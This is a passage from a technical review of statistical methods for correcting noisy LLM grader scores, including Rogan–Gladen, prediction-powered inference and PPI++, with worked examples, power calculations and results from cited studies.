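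$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}\,(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{sens}\,(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}\right]$$

where *n* is the number of responses that only the grader has labelled, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of incorrect and correct responses in the calibration set. The three terms in the brackets come from chance in the graded sample, in the estimate of specificity and in the estimate of sensitivity. Specificity matters more when many responses are incorrect, because it only affects those. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction.

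For example, if system A has 1,000 graded responses and a calibration set of 200, of which 120 are correct, the three terms are 0.00022, 0.00042 and 0.00027. The estimate of specificity therefore contributes nearly half of the uncertainty. Dividing by J² then multiplies the total by 2.8. The corrected score is 0.60, with a margin of error of 9.9 points. With 100,000 graded responses the margin would still be 8.6 points, because grading more responses reduces only the first term.

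Lee and colleagues also adjust the formula for small samples. They add one right and one wrong verdict to the counts behind each error rate, add about two passes and two failures to the graded sample, and shift the centre of the interval slightly. In their simulations with 1,000 graded responses and 200 calibration labels, the adjusted 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, whatever value they set for it.

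They also derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of calibration labels between incorrect and correct responses:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1 - \text{specificity}}{1 - \text{sensitivity}}}$$

The rule assigns more labels to the more common kind of response and to the kind that the grader more often gets wrong. With this grader and 200 labels, the evaluator should label about 50 incorrect and 150 correct responses if the reported score is 0.84, and roughly the reverse if it is 0.36. The evaluator first estimates the error rates from a pilot of about ten responses of each kind. The rule is an approximation for accurate graders. It can be awkward to follow because nobody knows which responses are correct until someone has labelled them, so it is easiest to apply to a collection that already has labels.

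A calibration set with very few responses of one kind can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied Rogan–Gladen to a grader that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate used only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A corrected rate is negative whenever the reported rate is lower than the estimated share of negatives that the grader wrongly passes. An estimate from three labels can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a single label can change it substantially.

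With an accurate grader, the correction may change little. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction did not change the study's main conclusions. It moved reported rates of around 20% by less than a percentage point, because false positives and false negatives almost exactly cancel at that rate. Rates of 5 to 8% moved more. By the formula, a reported 5% becomes about 2%, so when a finding is rare, even a small error rate can produce more than half of the reported cases.

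### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't use the error rates. It measures the average grader bias on the calibration set and subtracts it:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - (\hat p_{\text{cal}} - \bar y)$$

Here *p̂*<sub>cal</sub> is the share of the calibration set that the grader passes, and *ȳ* is the share that is correct according to the reference labels. Suppose that people pass 120 of 200 randomly chosen responses from system A and the grader passes 132. The bias is 12 / 200 = 0.06, so the reported score of 0.66 becomes 0.60. The formula also works for scores on a scale, such as marks out of ten, using averages instead of shares.

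PPI can be less precise than ignoring the grader altogether, because a poor grader's errors add noise. A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by starting from *ȳ* and adjusting it:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

If the grader passes more of the calibration set than of the other responses, the calibration set was probably a little too easy, and the formula lowers the estimate. The weight *λ* sets how far. With *λ* = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI, and with *λ* = 0 it uses only the reference labels. The most precise choice for right-or-wrong labels is

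$$\lambda^* = \frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J}{p(1-p)}$$

where *m* is the size of the calibration set. Evaluators estimate this weight from the data. For system A, with 1,000 graded responses and 200 calibration labels, it is 0.53. Suppose that by chance people pass 63% of the calibration set and the grader passes 68% of it. The estimate is then 0.63 + 0.53 × (0.66 − 0.68) = 0.62.

### Precision with a good and a poor grader

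The table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a true score of 0.60 with 1,000 graded responses and 200 randomly chosen calibration labels. The better grader is the one from the running example, and the poorer one has sensitivity and specificity both equal to 0.6.

| Method | Better grader (J = 0.6) | Poorer grader (J = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels only | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.9 | 37 |
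| PPI | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| PPI++ | 5.6 | 6.7 |

Rogan–Gladen is less precise here than averaging the 200 reference labels, even with the better grader. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for it to be more precise, a grader that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect responses must be right more than about 85% of the time, even with unlimited labels from the grader. At 90% accuracy, Rogan–Gladen is more precise only for true scores between about 0.17 and 0.83.

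The poorer grader hardly worsens the PPI++ estimate, because *λ* falls along with J and the estimate relies more on the reference labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ranking holds generally for right-or-wrong labels. In large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is more precise than PPI, and PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen, unless the grader is perfect. The paper also proves that no well-behaved estimator using the same labels can be more precise than PPI++ in this setting. In its simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than PPI's. Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++'s when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6.

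Chen and colleagues then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and a random 10% of the votes as calibration labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Average interval width |
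|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

An interval 0.76 wide barely narrows down a win rate. Lee and colleagues had obtained much narrower Rogan–Gladen intervals, 0.18 to 0.27 wide at the 95% level, from older Chatbot Arena data. The newer test was unusually hard, with only 41 to 49 calibration labels per comparison and J between 0.14 and 0.46. But evaluators do use graders this poor, and PPI++ worked adequately with the same labels.

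### When the share of correct responses changes

PPI and PPI++ need calibration labels from a random sample of the responses that the evaluator is scoring. Rogan–Gladen can use an older calibration set, even if its share of correct responses is different, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

Suppose a new version of system A is right 80% of the time, and the evaluator reuses the old calibration set, in which 60% of answers were correct. The grader reports 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.30 = 0.78, and Rogan–Gladen recovers 0.80. PPI subtracts the old bias of 0.06 and gives 0.72, although the bias on the new version is −0.02. PPI++ with the old weight gives 0.60 + 0.53 × (0.78 − 0.66) = 0.66. Both the PPI and PPI++ estimates are further from the true 0.80 than the uncorrected 0.78.

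Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with a true score of 0.50 and calibration sets in which 25 to 75% of responses were correct. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout. PPI was biased whenever the calibration share differed from 50%, and by the formula its error is 10 points when that share is 25% or 75%. Chen and colleagues leave such differences to future work, so their ranking of the methods applies only when calibration labels are drawn at random from the same responses.

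An evaluator may deliberately balance the calibration set, for example to include enough of a rare kind of response. Rogan–Gladen can use such a set directly, while PPI needs weights that restore the original proportions.

### One calibration set for several systems

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of correct responses changes, so evaluators could measure a grader's error rates once and use them for every system. This saves many labels, but it depends on the grader making the same kinds of error on every system.

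In the earlier example, the grader's specificity was 0.7 on system A and 0.5 on system B. Correcting B's reported 0.72 with A's error rates gives (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.70, but B's true score is 0.55. A's corrected score is 0.60, so the correction increases A's apparent deficit from 6 points to 10.

Fiedler derives the general formula. If an evaluator corrects one system's score with error rates from another, the corrected score is off by

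$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta_{\text{sens}} - (1-\theta)\,\Delta_{\text{spec}}}{J}$$

where *θ* is the true score of the system with borrowed rates, each Δ is the grader's rate on that system minus its rate on the calibration system, and J comes from the calibration system. For system B this is 0.45 × 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.15.

Dividing by J is unavoidable when systems share a calibration set. The grader multiplies true differences by J, so the correction has to multiply reported differences by 1/J, which also multiplies the effect of uneven errors by 1/J. This factor is 1.7 when J is 0.6 and 5 when J is 0.2. PPI++ requires the same division. Fiedler proves that using it with a shared calibration set requires *λ* = 1/J, and that the formula is then identical to Rogan–Gladen.

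Fiedler's test on MMLU-Pro questions, where the grader read each system's reasoning without its final answer, shows how severe the problem is. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 71.8%, a true difference of +0.048. Mistral Large, as grader, passed 98.8% of Qwen2.5's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, so the raw scores put Gemma 3 behind, with a difference of −0.127. Fiedler then corrected both scores with error rates from Qwen2.5's responses, as a team might when it has labels for an existing system and wants to assess a new one. J on those responses was 0.38, so the correction multiplied the difference by 2.6. From the corrected difference of −0.330 (95% interval −0.493 to −0.194), an evaluator would have concluded with high confidence that Gemma 3 was much worse, although it was the better system.

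Here are the results with Mistral Large for all four subjects. Each figure is Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen2.5's, with the 95% interval in brackets. The shared correction and PPI++ used the same number of reference labels, and the separate Rogan–Gladen correction for each system used twice as many.

| Subject | True difference | Raw scores | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
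|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.003 | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.037 (−0.176 to 0.081) | −0.009 (−0.084 to 0.059) |
| Biology | +0.048 | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | +0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) |
| Law | +0.026 | +0.025 (−0.014 to 0.064) | +0.126 (−0.071 to 0.374) | −0.130 (−0.457 to 0.245) | +0.011 (−0.077 to 0.103) |
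| Engineering | +0.012 | +0.093 (0.056 to 0.128) | +0.208 (0.122 to 0.319) | −0.073 (−0.291 to 0.122) | +0.044 (−0.049 to 0.133) |

The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores in every subject. In mathematics, it gave high confidence in a difference between two systems that were practically tied, even though the grader's J did not differ significantly between them. In law, the raw scores gave an accurate difference only by luck. The grader gave 0.72 and 0.70 to systems whose true scores were 0.33 and 0.31, and the two errors of about 0.39 cancelled when one score was subtracted from the other.

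PPI++ with separate calibration was the most reliable method, but its interval for biology still missed the true difference. Chance may explain part of this miss, because Fiedler split the questions into calibration and test sets only once per subject, and with such a poor grader the estimate depends heavily on which questions were in the calibration set. The other grader, Gemma 4 31B, gave a similar result (+0.137), but it used the same split, so the two results are not independent evidence of a problem with the method.

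Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoid the false confidence, but their intervals are often too wide to be useful. Crayton had the same problem when correcting each prompt separately with 48 labels per prompt. In one comparison, the difference was 11.3 points according to the pipeline and 7.0 according to the reference labels. The corrected difference was 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

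An evaluator who wants to reuse a calibration can first test it on a small set of labelled responses from each new system. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 per system. Using responses from Llama 3.3 70B, they fitted a curve that predicts the scores of GPT-5, the reference grader, from those of GPT-4.1-nano. They then checked whether the curve's average error was zero on four other systems. It passed for the same model run again, the same model with a different prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a system instructed to be unhelpful, overstating that system's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

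This test detects large failures with few labels, but it can easily miss small ones. For the grader in the running example, 100 labels estimate the average error only to within about 8 points, which is wider than the gap between many competing systems. For a close comparison, the evidence favours labelling a random sample from each system and using PPI++. Reusing one set of error rates is easier to justify when J is high and the differences between systems are large.

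### Adding information about the grader

Error rates can also depend on features of the response, such as length. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long responses, correcting each group's score and then combining the results. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* instead proposes a Bayesian regression model that estimates the systems' quality together with grader biases, such as a preference for longer responses or for models from the grader's own family.

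When reference labels are scarce, an evaluator can restrict the error rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum likelihood, which estimates the true score, sensitivity and specificity by choosing the values that together make the observed labels most probable. A few unusual labels could pull the estimated error rates to unlikely values, so the paper calculates a 75% credible interval for each rate from the reference labels and allows only values inside it. For example, if the grader has found 9 of 10 true positives, the method considers only sensitivities between about 0.71 and 0.94.

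On toxic comments and unsafe model responses, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the same gain as having 10% more reference labels. A version that grouped responses by the grader's confidence and applied separate limits to each group reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few reference labels.

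The limits can also introduce bias. If an evaluator fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, the resulting error in the score remains as the grader labels more responses, while the advantage in precision fades. When failures are rare, most of this bias comes from a wrong false-positive rate. Shen and colleagues prove these results only for fixed values. Their own intervals widen or narrow with the number of labels, which should reduce the bias, but the evidence for this is experimental.

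## How much statistical power cheap labels add

Correcting a score removes the grader's average error, but chance can still easily hide a real difference between two systems. Statistical power is the probability that an evaluation detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a test at the 5% level. They then detect a difference of that size four times in five, and wrongly conclude that two equally good systems differ one time in twenty.

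How much power cheap labels add depends on what the evaluator can assume about the grader. If the grader makes the same kinds of error on both systems being compared, its labels can replace reference labels, and grading more responses adds as much power as needed. Otherwise the evaluator needs reference labels from each system, and cheap labels only reduce the number required, often by less than a factor of two.

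### Chance in the questions, the responses and the marks

Suppose a perfect grader scores two systems whose true rates are *θ*<sub>A</sub> and *θ*<sub>B</sub>. If each system answers its own random set of questions, the number of questions each one needs is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\theta_A(1-\theta_A) + \theta_B(1-\theta_B)}{(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power, and the square of their sum is 7.84. Distinguishing a true rate of 0.50 from one of 0.60 therefore takes 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 = 384 questions per system. Distinguishing 0.50 from 0.55 takes 1,560.

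This formula combines two kinds of noise that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates. Data noise comes from the random selection of questions. Prediction noise comes from randomness in the system's responses, since a language model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

Averaging several responses to each question reduces prediction noise. Comparing the systems question by question, called a paired comparison, reduces data noise, because similar systems tend to find the same questions hard. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with systems that solve about half of them:

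| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one response per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many responses averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one response per question | 8 points |
| Paired, many responses averaged | 2–4 points |

These differences are just large enough to be statistically significant. If the true difference were this size, the result would be significant about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large.

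Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of systems and found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. With one response per question, the variance of a paired difference was typically about *θ*(1 − *θ*), roughly half the unpaired variance. At that variance, distinguishing a score of 0.50 from 0.60 takes about 196 shared questions instead of 384. Averaging ten responses per question to reduce prediction noise requires ten times as many labels, which a cheap grader can make affordable.

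The grader adds a third source of randomness, because it may score the same response differently on another run. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) had two small graders score responses to 29 questions 50 times each. Differences between runs made up about 42% of the variance in single scores from GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini. Averaging four runs would cut these shares to about 16% and 7%, but it would not correct mistakes the grader makes every time. For right-or-wrong labels, sensitivity and specificity already include this randomness.

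### How a noisy grader shrinks a difference

The earlier grader, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a J of 0.6, turns true rates of 0.50 and 0.60 into expected scores of 0.60 and 0.66, so the evaluator has to detect a difference of 6 points instead of 10. Because the variances hardly change, the number of questions needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/J², or 2.8. The exact figure is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2244) / 0.0036 = 1,011 questions per system.

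| Grader | J | Questions to separate 0.50 from 0.60 | Questions to separate 0.50 from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 384 | 1,560 |
| Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | 0.6 | 1,011 | 4,121 |
| Sensitivity 0.6, specificity 0.6 | 0.2 | 9,792 | 39,192 |

The cheap labels can still cost much less in total. At the prices given earlier, one label costs 2.8 cents from the top commercial model and 0.035 cents from the cheap tier. If the top model graded perfectly, labelling 384 responses from each of two systems would cost about $21.50. Labelling 1,011 from each with the cheap grader would cost about 71 cents. At an eightyfold price difference, the cheap grader costs less for the same power as long as its J is above about 0.11.

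That comparison leaves out the cost of generating the responses. The cheap grader needs 627 more responses from each system, and if each costs more than about 1.7 cents to generate, the extra responses cost more than the cheaper grading saves. A response from an AI agent working on a long task can easily cost more than that. A benchmark may also have too few questions. HAERAE-Vision has 653, which is enough for the perfect grader here but not for the one with a J of 0.6.

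### Errors that more questions cannot remove

More questions make a biased comparison more convincing without making it more accurate. In the earlier example of persuasive wrong answers, the grader gave system B 0.72 and system A 0.66, although A was better. With 1,000 questions per system, an evaluator would find B significantly better about 83% of the time, and with 5,000, almost every time.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much graders differ in the systems they favour. Nine graders scored responses from 42 systems on a scale of 0 to 5. Anand then split the error variance of a system's average score into four parts:

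$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{sq}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sg}}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sqg}}{n_q n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_q n_g n_r}$$

Here *n<sub>q</sub>*, *n<sub>g</sub>* and *n<sub>r</sub>* are the numbers of questions, graders and repeated gradings. The first term reflects different questions being hard for different systems, and the second reflects graders favouring different systems. The third reflects graders disagreeing about one system's response to one question, and the last is the remaining randomness. Adding questions shrinks every term except the second.

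With one grader, the smallest significant difference was 0.63 points on 30 MT-Bench questions and still 0.54 on the full 80. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, all below 0.54 points on this scale, with a median of 0.17. The comparison is somewhat unfair as a test of those papers' results because Anand's panel included a deliberately weak grader and an outdated one, and used a generic rubric that separated systems less well than MT-Bench's own.

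In a smaller test with 12 systems and four graders, asking graders which of two responses was better nearly removed the second term. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Even with the order balanced and 500 questions, a single grader could detect only win-rate differences of about 10 points or more.

### What cheap labels are worth next to reference labels

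When the grader's errors may differ between systems, the evaluator can label a random sample from each system and use PPI++, the estimator from the previous section that adjusts the reference average with cheap labels. Suppose there are *m* reference labels and so many cheap ones that chance no longer affects the grader's overall average. If *y* is the reference label and *g* the grader's, the variance of the estimate is

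$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y) - 2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(y,g) + \lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(g)}{m}$$

It is smallest when *λ* = Cov(*y*, *g*) / Var(*g*), which gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y)\,(1-\rho^2)}{m}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two labels. Without the cheap labels the variance would be Var(*y*) / *m*. The cheap labels therefore have the same effect as multiplying the number of reference labels by the sample efficiency factor:

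$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \text{where } \rho^2 = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)J^2}{p(1-p)} \text{ for right-or-wrong labels}$$

When the true rate is 0.50, the grader with a J of 0.6 has a *p* of 0.60 and a *ρ*² of 0.25 × 0.36 / 0.24 = 0.375, so the factor is 1.6. This means 200 reference labels and unlimited cheap labels from this grader give the same precision as 320 reference labels alone.

The factor rises steeply only when the grader is very accurate, and is lower for systems that are nearly always right. The values in the table are for a grader that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect responses.

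| Grader's accuracy | Factor when the system is right 50% of the time | Factor when the system is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 25 | 9.7 |

Adding more cheap labels soon stops helping. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) estimated how many of a shopping search engine's top four results were relevant, using human labels for 30 queries and model labels for 60,000. The human labels alone gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding labels from Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50 for $946, and labels from the smaller Claude 3 Haiku reduced it to 3.86 for $79. These reductions are equivalent to having about 1.6 and 1.3 times as many human-labelled queries, or 19 and 10 extra.

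Divekar also found that 3,000 model-labelled queries worked nearly as well as 60,000. Using the smaller set cuts the labelling cost to a twentieth, so Sonnet's labels cost about $2.50 for each human-labelled query they replace and Haiku's about 40 cents. This saves money only if human labels cost more, but few experts would label a query for less.

### Less power from corrections based on error rates

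In the previous section's example, the Rogan–Gladen correction was less precise than the reference labels alone, and an experiment with real graders suggests that this is common. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. They compared how many human labels were needed to calibrate each grader with how many were needed to measure the system's accuracy directly.

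Calibration needed fewer human labels than direct labelling in only 6 of the 56 pairs, even assuming unlimited cheap labels and an ideal split of the human ones. It never needed fewer on a second benchmark, which had images. Calibration did best when GPT-5.5 graded the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, where direct labelling would have taken 1.45 times as many human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct labelling.

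*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a system passes a safety test only if its failure rate is shown to be below a limit. Suppose the limit is 25%. People have labelled 100 responses and found 15 failures, and a grader has labelled 10,000 more. A test at the 5% level that uses only the human labels allows up to 17 failures, so the system passes.

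Feng and colleagues' test first converts the limit on the failure rate into a limit on the share of responses the grader flags. If the grader flags 90% of failures and 30% of sound responses, a 25% limit becomes 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 45%. The test then subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, mostly about the grader's error rates, which lowers the limit to 38%. A system with a true failure rate of 15% will have about 39% of its responses flagged, so it will probably fail the test even though its failure rate is below the 25% limit.

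A better grader, one that flags 95% of failures and 5% of sound responses, reverses the result. The system then passes comfortably, and even a system with a failure rate near 21% has a 50% chance of passing. With the human labels alone, the failure rate would have to be about 18% for the same chance. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that PPI methods have more power, but they prefer to estimate the grader's error rates because an evaluator can also use them to see what is wrong with the grader.

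### A grader no more accurate than the system

Evaluators most need help with new systems, which may be better than any available grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that in this situation cheap labels can at best halve the number of reference labels needed. Their argument has four premises:

1. Both the reference label and the grader's label are binary, such as right or wrong, and the evaluator wants to know the system's average score.
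2. The estimate has to be unbiased for every system, since grader bias can differ between systems and change their order.
3. The reference labels come from a uniform random sample, and the evaluator has no separate model of which questions are hard. PPI++ with the best weight is then the most precise unbiased estimator, so no method can exceed a factor of 1/(1 − *ρ*²).
4. The grader agrees with the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right.

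It follows from the fourth premise that *ρ*² is at most 0.5, which limits the factor to 2.

Counting the errors helps to explain why. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the grader agrees with the reference labels on 90% of them, so the grader makes 100 errors. If it catches 80 of the 100 incorrect responses, it misses 20, and its other 80 errors must be correct responses that it failed. Only half of the 160 responses it fails are actually wrong. Any grader that meets the fourth premise is right at most half the time when it marks a response incorrect.

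In this example the factor is 1.5. The best possible grader with 90% agreement would catch all 100 incorrect responses and wrongly fail 100 others, which gives a factor of 1.8. In general, the maximum is 2*θ*, so the factor approaches 2 only for a system that is almost never wrong.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The grader answered each question itself, without the answer key, and marked the system's answer correct if the two matched. The factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when the leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker system. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 graded Llama 3 70B, a weaker model.

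On MT-Bench, where GPT-4's preferences stood in for those of human experts, the factor came close to 2 for some of the six systems but never reached it. Correcting each MMLU subject separately rarely gave a factor above 2. Recording the grader's confidence instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, this raised the factor slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

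### Why high agreement does not help

The limit applies no matter how often the grader agrees with people, as long as the system is right at least that often. A grader can have high agreement and no bias and still add no statistical power. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and a grader marks a random 5% of its responses as wrong. The grader gets the average score exactly right and agrees with the reference labels on 90.5% of responses. But its labels are unrelated to which responses are wrong, so the correlation is zero and the factor is 1.

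A grader's agreement rate is also a poor guide to how well it ranks systems. A grader with an agreement rate of *r* can overstate or understate a system's score by up to 1 − *r*. With 90% agreement, the order of two systems is therefore certain only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but when it graded the ten best systems on the test, its ranking was badly wrong. A simulated grader that was right only 60% of the time, but made its errors at random, ranked the systems almost perfectly.

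### Where the limit does not apply

The fourth premise compares the grader's accuracy at grading with the system's accuracy at answering, and it is plausible only when the two tasks are about equally hard. Dorner and colleagues say that cheap labels can help more when grading is substantially easier than the task or when there is enough data to train a specialised grader. They add that many companies use weaker systems to save money, that these systems also need evaluating, and that the grader may be more accurate than they are. In a more general version of the proof, the factor can be up to 8 for a grader that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system.

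An answer key is probably the most practical way to get past the limit, because it makes grading much easier than answering. For a benchmark that will test many systems, writing a key may be a better use of expert time than labelling more responses from each system.

### Evaluations with fewer than 100 items

Many teams test their systems on a few dozen items, too few for some common statistical methods. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents evalstats, a Python package that chooses methods suited to small samples. The choices come from simulations with 15 to 100 items. The package uses Wilson's interval for a single pass rate. For the difference between two systems' pass rates on the same items, it uses the Bonett–Price interval, which adjusts the usual formula for small samples.

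Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data, for fewer than 100 items. Most types of bootstrap interval were too narrow. One demonstration compared eight prompts for sorting customer support tickets. It treated the results on 120 tickets as the truth and repeatedly drew samples of 20 from them. An ordinary bootstrap interval contained the true difference between two prompts in 88% of draws instead of the intended 95%.

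Choosing the prompt with the highest score would have been suboptimal in 43% of the draws. The intervals that evalstats uses are wider. With 20 tickets, they rarely showed any difference among the eight prompts and ruled out even the worst one in only 3% of draws, so the test had too little power to choose among them. With 80 tickets, they ruled out the worst prompt in 97% of draws.

Arawjo also simulated researchers who check that a grader agrees with people and then run significance tests on its uncorrected scores. With five-point scores, false positives were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. False positives were probably most common in this range because a grader with little random error scores so consistently that even a small bias towards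 one system looks statistically significant. With right-or-wrong labels, higher kappa lowered the risk, but false positives could still occur 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81.

In a demonstration with real data, six models scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. The average of the models' scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human ratings. The model scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human ratings of all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). With 30 human ratings per topic and a PPI correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the corrected analysis with 300 random samples of human ratings, and 3.7% of them produced a false finding.

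The correction prevents false findings, but it may not add much power. With *m* human labels among *N* responses that the grader has scored, the equivalent number of human labels is

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2\,(1 - m/N)}$$

If *ρ*² is 0.4, 30 human labels among 300 graded responses give about as much statistical power as 47 human labels alone. Labelling another 17 responses by hand may be easier than setting up and checking a grader. Arawjo suggests using a grader only if *ρ*² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and considers a grader with *ρ*² below 0.2 not worth the effort. The package requires at least 15 human labels for a correction, and Arawjo recommends 30 for each system or condition.

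### Wrong conclusions from model-labelled data

Researchers also use language models to label large collections of text and then test hypotheses about them, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Labelling errors that are more common in one group than the other can create, hide or reverse a difference between the groups. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by repeating 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 models and testing 2,361 hypotheses, first with human labels and then with each model's labels.

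The table reports false positives as a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and missed and reversed differences as shares of the hypotheses for which the human labels did show one. The overall rate weights the two groups equally.

| Labels from | Wrong conclusions overall | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
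| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% | 33% | 46% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35% | 30% | 34% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32% | 27% | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 29% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random guessing | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Conclusions drawn from the 1B model's labels were wrong nearly as often as those drawn from random labels. Above about 7 billion parameters, size made much less difference, and GPT-4o-mini was only two points worse than GPT-4o. The improvement with size came mostly from fewer missed or reversed differences. False positives stayed near 30% at every size, far above the 5% the test should allow. Random labels rarely produced false positives because their errors were unrelated to the groups the researchers were comparing.

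Accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, some model and prompt combinations had an F1 of 0.93 but led to wrong conclusions half the time. Baumann and colleagues also found that wrong conclusions remained possible when a model passed the alternative annotator test, which checks whether it can replace one of several human labellers. The risk was highest for results close to the significance threshold, where even a second sample of human labels might have led to a different conclusion. Because the researchers counted any disagreement with the conclusion from human labels as an error, their error rates include some disagreements that a second human sample might also have produced. The rates stayed similar in checks that allowed for this.

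Human labels protected best against false positives. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30 to 38% when researchers relied on model labels or mixed the two without correction. Two correction methods related to PPI also reduced false positives, but they missed real differences far more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model. But when researchers had very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model reduced that rate.

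## Dividing a budget between a cheap and an expensive grader

The calculations so far took the number of reference labels as given. In practice, an evaluator with a limited budget must decide how many responses to grade with the cheap grader and how many of those to also send to the expensive one. One approach is to send a random share, which gives an accurate average score. Another is to send only the responses on which the cheap grader's confidence is low, which gives more accurate labels for individual responses but can bias the average.

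### Sending a random share

Angelopoulos and colleagues work out how large the random share should be. Every response gets a cheap label, and each one also has a probability *p* of getting an expensive label. The estimate of the expensive grader's average score is

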